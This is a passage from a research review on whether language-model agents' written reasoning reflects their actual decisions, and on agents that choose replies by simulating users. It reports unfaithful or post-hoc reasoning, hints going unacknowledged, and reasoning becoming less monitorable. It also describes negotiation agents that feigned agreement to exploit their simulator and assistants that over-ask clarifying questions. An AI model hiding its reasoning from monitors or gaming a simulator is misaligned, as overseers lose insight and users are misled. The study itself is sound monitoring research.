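- A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the wording. If the answer changes, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on the reasoning varied with the model and the task. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) later applied these edits and filler to two models that answer questions about sound, and found that their answers generally depended on what they had written. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) added other edits, such as inserting a step written by another model or a random paragraph from Wikipedia.

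Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined how task difficulty affects how much a model relies on its written steps. They took correct multi-step answers from Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The new answer was wrong in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic (where the model's normal accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on knowledge questions (74.8%) and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks (57.9%). The model therefore seems to rely more on its written steps for tasks that are harder for it.

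The inserted error may not have caused every wrong answer, because a model that struggles with a question could also get it wrong on a second attempt. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation to task difficulty and less than 1% to the kind of edit. But the kind of edit clearly also matters on multistep arithmetic, where a changed number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of continuations, compared with at most 24.2% for misleading statements in words.

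These studies use questions with a single answer. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) edited the reasoning of an agent that had to archive every unlocked log file in a small file system without touching a locked one. The first message listed the locked files. Every second turn, a background event switched the lock on one file. The agent saw the file's name but not its new state, so it had to work out the current locks from the history.

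When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. The rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. The benefit remained even when the scaffold deleted the reasoning after every turn, so most of the benefit came from reasoning immediately before acting.

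Mouseli and Moayedi then took 400 saved situations per model and changed only the text just before the command. The table shows what share of attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in the model's own reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning the model wrote in another episode | 82% | 40% |
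| An accurate table of locks and file locations | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Filler made almost no difference, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit. A correct table of the locks helped much less than the model's own reasoning, and the agent often moved a file that the table listed as locked. The reasoning must have supplied more than the facts, most likely a conclusion about what to do next.

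Swapping the reasoning between two histories supports this explanation. The histories differed only in whether one file was locked. When Qwen3-8B received the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. It never did so with the reasoning it had written for the actual history. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 cases after the swap. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one case. The agent seems to have followed the conclusion and the intended steps more than the stated facts behind them.

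The result was less consistent when the lock had switched since the start. With swapped reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 cases, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number rose only from 7 to 12 of 303.

An old conclusion can also mislead an agent that does not reason again. Mouseli and Moayedi chose situations in which an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and then announced that the lock had switched. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the context and in 10 with the notes removed. When it reasoned first, it still made the mistake in 21 cases with the notes present. A plan is also an old note, so it could cause similar mistakes once the situation has changed.

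When episodes lasted sixteen turns instead of eight, keeping all of Qwen3-8B's earlier reasoning as notes did lower its error rate, from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned before each command. The full list of events always stayed in the context, so notes may help more in scaffolds that drop old results.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that transplanted reasoning had a similar effect on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to cross a grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They combined the prompt from one situation with part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different move, and then forced the model to choose. On average, it gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in the prompt's situation 0.13 to 0.17.

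Robots can follow altered reasoning too. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a robot policy wrote out its reasoning before moving. Swapping object names in that reasoning lowered its success rate from 97.3% to 76.5%, even though the instruction was still correct. In both failures the researchers inspected, the robot acted on the object named in the altered text. Swapping objects in the instruction while keeping the reasoning correct caused a larger drop of 38 percentage points, but the two swaps followed different procedures.

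These edits show that written reasoning can control what an agent does. They don't establish that the agent's original reasoning was an accurate account of how it reached its decision, because replacing the text could change the action even if the model had settled on that action first and then written reasoning to match.

### From reasoning to decision to action

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested language models playing Texas Hold'em poker for two kinds of mismatch between written reasoning and behavior. An agent may state one decision but act on another, or it may state a decision that does not follow from its reasoning.

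The players' actions rarely differed from their stated choices when they had to write the choice on a separate line beginning with the word DECISION. The mismatch was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, it was 1.4% of the responses that contained the tag. An earlier measurement gave much higher rates, 26.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It used a program that searched each response for phrases such as "should raise" and compared the last one with the action. The program often picked the wrong action when a response mentioned two, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

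The tag therefore removed most of the apparent mismatch. It also made consistency easy, because the model wrote the decision and the action in the same response, with no new cards or bets in between. These results provide little evidence about plans whose steps the agent must remember through many tool calls. They also cannot show when the model made its choice, because a model that had decided before reasoning would also write a matching tag.

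To test the step from reasoning to decision, Wang had the players write out their numbers. Equity is a player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot after the player has paid. The prompt gave the players a rule and had them restate it:

- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds
- otherwise call.

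In one hand, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The rule requires a raise, because 0.42 is above 0.217. Haiku copied the rule correctly but then called, giving its hand's "marginal strength" as the reason.

Haiku matched a reference program's choice in 62.1% of decisions. Among its mistakes in which all the labelled lines were present, 37.8% came with a poor estimate of its equity, 33.4% broke the stated rule despite reasonable estimates, and 28.8% were close calls. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in 3.1% of its decisions, compared with 11.3% of Haiku's.

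In 99.5% of the cases where Haiku broke the rule, it was more cautious than the rule required. Some of this imbalance may come from the rule itself, because when the rule calls for a raise, the only way to break it is to do something more cautious. Wang attributes the pattern partly to a habit of hedging, and tested this by telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualifications. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

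In these hands, the labelled lines do not account for the decision, so something else must have settled it, perhaps a general impression that the hand was weak. Such an impression sometimes appeared in Haiku's explanation, so the complete response could be more informative than the rule alone. The rule also came from the prompt and is a crude guide to poker, so departing from it may have been sensible. The flight agent would do the same if it listed the 7:10 at €75, restated that it should book the earliest flight under €80, and then chose the 11:40.

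### Choices that settle before the text states them

The most direct way to test whether a written plan reflects the model's computation is to look for a decision inside the model before the model writes it down. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude plans rhyme words before it completes a line of poetry. They used circuit tracing, which follows how a model's internal features combine to produce its output. Jia and Mu note that circuit tracing can distinguish real computation from a made-up explanation, but it takes so much work that researchers have applied it only to individual examples.

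A less demanding method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model from its hidden states. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single hidden state held enough information to predict several later tokens. *Emergent response planning in LLMs* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) is among the studies that decode a model's future response this way. But a line of verse or the next few words is much shorter than an agent's plan, and a model that prepares a rhyme in advance may not do the same for a sequence of tool calls.

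Agents constantly have to decide whether to call a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a probe to predict this decision from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. The probe's AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two outcomes, was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

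A probe could predict the outcome accurately from clues in the prompt, even if the model had not yet made a choice. In some of the test questions, the list of available tools could be empty, and in others no tool suited the request. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the prompt would show how much the hidden states improve the prediction.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also steered the models by adding the average difference between hidden states with and without a tool call to the model's hidden states. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated task flipped none.

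The reasoning often adapted to the new choice. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. When steered, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. This shows that a model can write a plausible argument for a choice that something else has pushed it towards. But the steering continued during the reasoning, so the steering could have changed the choice at any point. Steering only before the first reasoning token would give better evidence of an early decision.

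Other researchers interrupt the reasoning and force the model to answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence, with three models working on mathematics, logic and science questions. They left out questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. In most of the remaining cases, confidence jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task.

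The text before the jump affected the model's answer more than the text after it. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted 20% of the numbers before the jump, gpt-oss-20b gave its original answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they corrupted 20% of the numbers after it. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence. But when they corrupted half the later numbers, the model gave its original answer only 72% of the time, so that text still had some influence.

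Okcu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their grid agent. The agent's preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a clear choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens. The preference also strengthened before the text mentioned any move, so the pattern was not just an effect of the agent repeating a move it had already written.

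Okcu and colleagues added one sentence asserting that the agent's second choice of move was correct. This changed the preferred move in 62.5% of cases where the agent had given its first choice a probability of at least 0.95, and in every case where the probability was below 0.7. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases overall. The agent's move had therefore settled only in the sense that the agent would have kept to it without the added text.

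When researchers force a model to answer before it finishes writing, it does a little more computation as it reads the request for an answer, and it may make its choice only then. The answer shows that the text so far is enough to produce it, but not that the model would have stopped considering alternatives.

A model also settles on its answer earlier for some kinds of questions than for others. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe and forced answers with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning and reported whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of mostly factual questions, the probe could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start, well before the monitor found any conclusion in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor both started near chance and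 improved at almost the same rate. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120b, because its answer could be detected in its hidden states somewhat before it appeared in the text on the harder questions too.

In other cases the decision appears much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a policy that can either act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a classifier that used only the text. It rose to 0.976 at the end, but the paper warns that a probe at that point may be reading a choice the model has just written.

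Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) showed in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe can be misleading even before the model writes its choice. When a model is about to name an option, its hidden state must contain information about that name. A probe might pick this up and appear to have found the final answer. To separate the upcoming name from the final answer, they used puzzles in which the model discussed a wrong option before giving the right answer. They then trained one probe to predict the option the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer.

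Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option, the first probe identified that option 96.6% of the time. The second probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. It could identify the final answer reliably only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before.

The result does not hold in every setting. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with private reasoning on multiple-choice questions, using a probe with access to all the reasoning so far, and the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option. The model, the questions and the type of probe all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. A probe of an agent's plan would need the same check, because a probe that predicts the 11:40 flight may have detected the agent's choice or only the flight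 that the model is about to mention.

### When the steps have to be written

The evidence for early decisions comes mostly from tasks the model can do with little or no writing. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from it. If a task needs more steps than the layers can perform, the model has to do part of the computation through the text it writes.

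The puzzles that Han and colleagues used seem to be of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B was correct 17.8% of the time when it had to answer directly, which is no better than guessing, and 51.1% of the time with written reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B answered 98.7% correctly with reasoning, yet the answer could not be recovered with the probe from its hidden states before it began reasoning. A better probe might have found something, but Llama's chance-level accuracy on direct answers is separate evidence that it had not worked out the solution in advance.

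Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock experiment is another example. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B could tell almost perfectly which files were locked if their status had not changed since it was last stated explicitly. After an odd number of switches, its AUROC was 0.28, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to give the old value. With its own reasoning in the context, the AUROC rose to 0.77. The written steps updated the lock status, which the model did not do reliably without them.

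A capable model can probably plan a single flight change without writing the steps down. If the traveller had five bookings with different fees and a shared budget, the totals would depend on one another, and the model might work them out in the written plan. A reader could then learn more from the plan, because the choice would depend on calculations in the text. Deleting those calculations or changing one of the fees would show whether the model relied on them.

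A plan the model needs can still be incomplete. The agent might calculate every total correctly but leave the airline's instruction to fill the 11:40 flight out of its plan. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 finding that when reasoning models use a hint, they acknowledge it less than 20% of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning it is harder to tell from the text what the model is doing.

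## Choosing a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation

An agent can choose a reply by simulating the conversation that might follow each candidate. The model writes a few candidate replies. For each one, a user simulator writes a possible answer, the model responds as the agent, and the two alternate for a few turns or until the conversation ends. A scoring rule rates how each simulation ends, and the scaffold sends the candidate whose simulations score highest on average. This procedure leaves the candidates unchanged, unlike methods that revise a single draft after predicting one reply to it.

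If *h* is the conversation so far and *u* is a candidate, the scaffold draws *S* continuations *z*₁, …, *z*_S from the simulator and computes

V̂(*u*) = (1/*S*) · Σₛ *r*(*h*, *u*, *z*ₛ),

where *r* is the score of a completed conversation. It then sends the candidate with the largest V̂.

In the flight example, one candidate message offers only the 11:40 at €75. The other also mentions that the 7:10 would cost €95 and asks which the traveller prefers. Suppose the scaffold simulates five continuations of each. A continuation scores 0 if the traveller gives up. If they accept a flight, it scores 100 minus 10 for each message they write to get there.

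After the first message, three simulated travellers accept at once and score 90 each. One objects that the 11:40 lands too late, then takes the 7:10 in a second reply, which scores 80. One gives up and scores 0. The average is (90 + 90 + 90 + 80 + 0) / 5 = 70. After the second message, four travellers choose a flight at once and one asks about the fee before choosing, so the average is (4 × 90 + 80) / 5 = 88. The scaffold sends the second message because its average is higher.

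One ending can noticeably change an average of five. If the traveller who gave up had accepted the 11:40, both messages would have averaged 88. More continuations would reduce this noise, but they would not correct the error if the simulator generates early meetings more often than real travellers have them. If real travellers always accepted the 11:40 at once, the first message would be worth 90 and be the better choice.

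### Early experiments

Three experiments from 2017 to 2023 show how the method developed. Their models are long out of date, but two of the experiments included conversations with real people, which are still informative.

The negotiating agents that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 simulated conversations through to the end. Two sides divided a set of books, hats and balls. Each side had its own values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and could not see the other side's values. Each side scored the value of the items it received, or 0 if there was no deal. Before each message, the agent sampled 10 candidates, simulated 5 endings for each, and used the scores of those endings to choose which candidate to send. It weighted each score by the probability of the predicted deal, because both sides scored 0 if they recorded different deals.

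| Agent | Average score against the imitation model | Average score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human negotiators | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Same, with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Further trained by self-play | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Same, with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Rollouts added 1.9 points to the imitation agent's score against the imitation model, and 0.5 points against a person. The simulator was almost exact in the first case because the same network played both the simulated partner and the real one. The difference therefore shows roughly how much simulator errors reduce the gain from rollouts, although people may also be harder to bargain with.

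The agent with rollouts reached fewer deals with people but scored higher in the ones it reached, averaging 7.1 compared with 6.2 without rollouts. Agents that planned for reward often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. Many people preferred to walk away with nothing, which the simulated partner did not reproduce well.

In *Improved Goal Oriented Dialogue via Utterance Generation and Look Ahead*, Ben-David, Carmeli and Anaby-Tavor (2021) used simulated replies for the narrower task of identifying what a customer wants. They reasoned that customers show in their next message whether the system has understood them. They trained T5, a text-to-text model from 2019, to generate that next message from the customer's first message and the system's response. The model then classified the customer's intent from all three messages.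 The table shows the accuracy of their most fully trained classifier on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations between people, and on SGD, in which crowd workers reworded computer-generated conversations.

| Customer's next message | MultiWOZ | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 74.2% |
| One generated message | 96.6% | 72.6% |
| Five generated messages and a majority vote | 98.3% | 75.8% |
| A random message | 94.8% | 64.3% |
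| The real message | 98.7% | 74.6% |

Using a single generated message made the classifier slightly worse, but taking a vote over five made it slightly better. The gain on MultiWOZ is only two or three of the 233 test conversations, but the SGD test set is much larger, with almost 5,000. On SGD, the vote over generated messages did better than the customer's real message, so accurate prediction cannot fully explain the gain. Some of it may come from combining five classifications.

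Ben-David and colleagues also tried this method on conversations with two competing intents. They simulated a conversation for each intent and combined the resulting predictions. This corrected 31% of the classifier's errors when they told the system which examples the classifier had gotten wrong while ranking the right intent second. It corrected only 2% when the system had to identify ambiguous cases from its own confidence.

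By 2023, a general-purpose model could play every part without further training. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduced GDP-Zero, which used ChatGPT to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. The system chose one of seven kinds of conversational move, then found a message to carry it out. It compared the moves using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that runs more simulations on promising branches.

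Each round of the search starts from the current conversation and follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · √(Σ *N*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *s* is the position in the tree, *Q* is the move's average result, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum covers all the moves at that position. The second term favours moves the search has rarely tried, and *c* sets its weight. As the search follows a branch, ChatGPT writes both the persuader's messages and the listener's answers. At the end of the branch, the scaffold adds a question about donating and samples ten answers, which it scores from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation. It then uses the result to update *Q* and *N* for every move on the path. After the last round, the system picks the move it has tried most often and sends the best message it has already written for that move.

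ChatGPT itself judged GDP-Zero's messages against plain ChatGPT's, and it tended to prefer longer messages. With 5 rounds of search, GDP-Zero took 18 seconds per message and its message was preferred 50.7% of the time, about chance. With 50 rounds, it took 740 seconds and was preferred 59.3% of the time. Encouraging more exploration gave 57.8% in 36 seconds, but encouraging it further gave 53.0%, so the 57.8% may be partly luck.

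In conversations with people, GDP-Zero searched for about 35 seconds before each message. The 40 people who talked to it rated it 4.38 out of 5 for being convincing, compared with 4.10 from the 35 who talked to plain ChatGPT. They also rated it less manipulative. The average probability of donating was 0.79 for GDP-Zero and 0.73 for ChatGPT, but Yu and colleagues do not report this difference as statistically significant. Current models would run the search faster but still need many extra calls for every message.

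The baselines in the negotiation and persuasion experiments did not use the same amount of computation as the agents that simulated the conversation. A fairer baseline would generate the same number of candidate replies and choose among them without simulating any answers.

### Choosing a clarifying question

Agents can also use simulated answers to decide what to ask. A good question separates the cases the agent cannot yet tell apart, and information theory provides a way to measure this. If the remaining cases would lead to the answer "yes" with probability *p* and "no" with probability 1 − *p*, the expected information gain in bits is

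IG = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Suppose the traveller has not told the flight agent whether they want the earlier or the later flight, a window or an aisle seat, and a checked bag or none. If the eight combinations are equally likely, the agent's uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Either answer to "Would you like a window seat?" leaves four equally likely combinations, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields 1 bit of information.

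The agent could instead ask whether the traveller wants the early flight, a window seat and no bag. Only one of the eight combinations leads to "yes", so there is a 1/8 chance that the answer settles all three choices and a 7/8 chance that it leaves seven cases, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain is 3 − (7/8 × 2.81), or about 0.54 bits.

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds a questioning method on this formula. The model proposes several questions, and a second prompt sorts the remaining cases by whether the answer to each question would be "yes" or "no". The model then proposes follow-up questions for each answer, up to three questions deep. A program adds up the information gains along each branch, weights them by the probability of the answers, and asks whichever of the initial questions has the highest expected total. It also divides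 each gain by 1 + |*p* − (1 − *p*)|/λ, where λ is a setting, which leaves the score of an even split unchanged and reduces that of a lopsided one.

This method needs much less from the simulator than a rollout does. The model only has to work out which cases fit each answer, so the wording and mood of the imagined user do not matter. The agent uses the simulated answers only to decide what to ask, and the real user then supplies the information.

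Hu and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, simplified medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting. When GPT-4 had a list of all possible faults, its success rate at troubleshooting rose from 43.7% with direct prompting to 67.3%, and the average conversation fell from 17.1 to 11.8 turns. Without the list, the success rate rose only from 38.4% to 43.5%. But on one of the two medical sets, the gain was larger without a list of diseases (from 45.7% to 67.4%) than with one (from 72.3% to 88.0%). The headline improvement of 38.1% is a relative gain, averaged over several models and tasks.

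Unlike the earlier experiments, this study compared Uncertainty of Thoughts with a method that used nearly the same number of tokens. That method, an adapted version of Tree of Thoughts, prompted GPT-4 to prefer questions that halve the possibilities and to judge the questions itself. In medical diagnosis, it succeeded 86.7% of the time with 9,300 tokens, compared with 92.5% for Uncertainty of Thoughts with 9,200. A version of Uncertainty of Thoughts that explored fewer branches succeeded 88.4% of the time with 4,700 tokens. Extra computation alone therefore does not explain the benefit. In another baseline, a separate model planned ahead in words before choosing the question. This baseline did worse than direct prompting on all five sets of tasks.

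GPT-4 also played the person answering, with the correct diagnosis or fault in its prompt. People checked a tenth of the conversations and judged about 93% to 94% of its answers accurate. Real users' answers fit the correct case less neatly. For example, someone with COVID-19 may not have a fever. The method removes a case completely as soon as an answer seems to contradict it, and if it removes the true case early, the agent's later questions can only distinguish between wrong ones. Hu and colleagues suggest updating the probability of each case instead.

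### Moving the simulation into training

A developer can avoid the cost of run-time simulation by using simulated conversations only for training. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. If *t*ᵢ is turn *i* of the conversation, made up of a user message and the assistant's response, the reward for the assistant's response *m*ⱼ in turn *j* is

MR(*m*ⱼ) = E[*R*(*t*₁, …, *t*ⱼ, *t*ⱼ₊₁, …, *t*ⱼ₊w | *g*)].

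The expectation averages over simulated versions of the next *w* turns, and *g* is the user's goal. *R* scores the whole conversation by adding task success to another model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, then subtracting a length penalty of at most 1. Wu and colleagues used *w* = 2 and averaged three samples. They then trained the model to prefer responses with higher rewards.

The user simulator, GPT-4o-mini, was given the user's goal. For a writing task, it received the finished document that the user was supposed to want, along with instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. A simulator at run time often can't be given the goal, because the agent doesn't know it. For example, the flight agent's simulator has no information about whether the traveller has a noon meeting.

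In simulated tests, the best-performing training method was a form of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Compared with the same base model prompted to be proactive, it raised accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of coding tests passed from 11.0% to 13.0%. On document editing, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the target document, rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The average relative gain of 18.5% makes the improvement sound larger than it is because the baselines were low. Rewarding only the immediate response, with the same scoring components, did worse than simulating future turns, and simulating more turns generally helped.

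The same model played the user in training and in these tests, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that simulator. The study with real users is therefore stronger evidence. Each of 201 people wrote a document over at least eight exchanges with one of three assistants: the base model, the proactively prompted model or CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the base model. People also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the proactively prompted model, which tended to ask unnecessary questions. The study did not include an assistant that simulated replies at run time, so it does not show whether simulation works better in training or at run time.

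Another test suggests that CollabLLM itself asks too many questions. On questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16.3% for the base model, but it directly answered only 72.3% of the clear ones, compared with 90.4%. The training simulator may have encouraged this. For writing tasks, its prompt required it to supply any details the assistant asked for, whereas a real user may lose patience. One person in the user study complained of having to repeat information.

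### How simulator errors affect the choice

Each simulated turn becomes part of the context for the next, so an unrealistic turn can affect every turn after it. If each turn has a 90% chance of being realistic, and a continuation is realistic only when all its turns are, then 81% of two-turn continuations are realistic but only 53% of six-turn ones. The true figures could be lower, because a model that continues from an odd turn is more likely to write another.

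In tree search, one unlikely simulated answer can distort a whole branch. If the simulated traveller mentions a noon meeting and the scaffold stores that answer, every later simulation in that branch is about a traveller in a hurry. GDP-Zero reduces this problem by storing only the sequence of moves in its tree. It keeps up to three versions of the conversation for each position, so the average result does not depend on one answer. In Yu and colleagues' tests, keeping several versions contributed more to persuasiveness than their method of selecting the final message. It also takes more time and does not help if all three versions share the same mistake.

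Errors that raise or lower every candidate's score equally do not change the choice. The harmful ones favour some candidates over others, which can be written as

V̂(*u*) = *V*(*u*) + *b*(*u*) + ε(*u*),

where *V* is the candidate's true value, *b* is the simulator's bias towards it, and ε is chance variation from having few samples. Simulating more continuations shrinks ε but leaves *b* unchanged.

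Choosing the highest estimate makes the problem worse, because it favours messages whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten messages are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the winner will look about 15 points better than it is. With two messages, the average gap is about 6 points. Writing more candidate messages makes the agent more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find one that does well only in simulation.

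Consistent with this pattern, Lewis and colleagues' agents often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the training data, messages that began this way usually came at the end of a negotiation, and partners rarely bargained further. The simulator had probably learned that such an opening leads to a deal, whatever comes after it.

An accurate simulator is not enough either. Qian and colleagues' agents did worse when forced to simulate, even with an exact copy of their environment. In that setup, though, the model decided what to simulate and how to use the result. In a rollout, the scaffold simulates every candidate reply and computes the averages, so the model cannot stop after one simulation that seems to confirm its first guess.

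Developers can look for simulator bias by recording the predicted score of each message the agent sends and comparing it with how the real conversation ends. If the predictions are consistently too high, the agent may be choosing messages because the simulator overrates them. This comparison covers only messages the agent sent, so developers would also have to send some of the rejected candidates to find out whether those would have done better.

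## Predicting the user's reply to a draft and revising it

Choosing among candidate messages by rollout takes several simulated conversations for every message sent. It takes less computation to write one draft, predict one reply to it, and fix whatever the user objects to in that reply. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this before the user sees anything, a method they call CToM. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for working out what other people know, want and intend.

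### One round of drafting and revising

Each turn begins with a plan of two or three sentences about what is still uncertain and whether the user could settle it. The model then writes a single letter that stands for draft, ask or commit. If it asks, the user sees the question and answers it. If it commits, the last draft the user saw becomes the final answer and the conversation ends. If it drafts, the scaffold starts a hidden loop:

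1. The model writes a complete draft.
2. The scaffold opens a turn under the user's role marker, labelled as anticipated, and the model writes there what it expects the user to say about the draft.
3. A fixed program classifies the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied.
4. If the label is "satisfied", the scaffold shows the draft to the user. Otherwise the model writes a new draft, with the earlier drafts and predictions still in its context.

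The loop allows three revisions, so the fourth draft goes to the user whatever reply the model predicts. The scaffold adds no instructions on how to revise, so the model has only the old draft and the predicted complaint to work from.

Suppose the flight agent has already found both Friday flights and the €35 change fee. It plans to offer the 11:40, chooses to draft, and writes, "I can move you to the 11:40 on Friday for €40 more." It predicts the reply "Does that include the change fee?", which the program classifies as unsatisfied. In the second draft, the agent gives the total of €75, says that this includes the fee, and asks whether to book. It now predicts "Yes, book it", so the traveller sees the second draft and doesn't have to ask about the fee.

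The program classifies replies using a list of wording rules and never checks the draft. It looks for a question mark or phrases such as "wrong", "still", "could you", "add" and "instead". A predicted "Great, please add it to my calendar" would probably trigger a needless revision, while an empty prediction counts as satisfied and ends the loop. Zeng and colleagues built the rules from tens of thousands of replies by their user simulator. On the mathematics replies among these, the rules classified 95.6% of replies to wrong answers and 19.6% of replies to correct answers as unsatisfied.

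### Training on the simulated user's replies

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and the larger Qwen3-32B played the user. The simulated user had the correct answer for mathematics problems, the full specification for coding tasks, or the author's notes for writing tasks, none of which the assistant had. It could point out a mistake but had instructions not to reveal the answer or the whole specification.

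For a draft that the simulated user saw, the training target is the reply it gave. For each discarded draft, Zeng and colleagues waited until the conversation had ended and then asked the simulator how it would have replied. The prediction loss is

*L*_pred = −(1/|*S*|) · Σ (1/|*ũ*|) · log π(*ũ* | *h*, *d*⁽⁰⁾, *û*⁽⁰⁾, …, *d*⁽ᵏ⁾).

Here *S* is the set of drafts with a target, *ũ* is the simulator's reply, |*ũ*| is its length in tokens, *h* is the visible conversation, and the *d*'s and *û*'s are the drafts and predictions so far in the round. The loss is small when the model assigns the simulator's reply a high probability. If it assigns the two tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, that reply contributes (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04 to the loss. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the contribution falls to 0.46.

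When the simulator comments on a discarded draft, its input includes the assistant's earlier hidden predictions. This may bias its comments towards those predictions, which would make the comments easier to predict.

The second part of the training is GRPO, in which each of four attempts at a task receives the reward *R* = *R*_task − 0.01 · *C*_effort. The effort term lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the number of user messages and the length of the visible text. This small penalty can still affect training because GRPO divides the differences between the attempts' rewards by their spread. When all four attempts succeed, only the effort penalty determines which ones are reinforced.

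Training adds the prediction loss to the GRPO loss, but caps the gradient of the prediction loss at half the size of GRPO's. The model receives no separate reward for accurate predictions.

### How much the prediction training adds

The table shows scores with their standard errors. The mathematics score is the percentage of competition problems solved, the coding score is the percentage of unit tests passed, and the writing score is ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the author's real article. In the first two rows, the assistant had a simple prompt without the loop.

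| Assistant | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no loop | 69.1 ± 2.0 | 34.0 ± 3.2 | 13.7 ± 0.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO, no loop | 74.1 ± 1.7 | 48.9 ± 3.2 | 17.9 ± 0.3 |
| Loop, task reward only | 77.2 ± 1.8 | 48.1 ± 3.2 | 18.1 ± 0.4 |
| Loop, task reward and effort penalty | 77.8 ± 1.8 | 47.0 ± 3.1 | 18.0 ± 0.4 |
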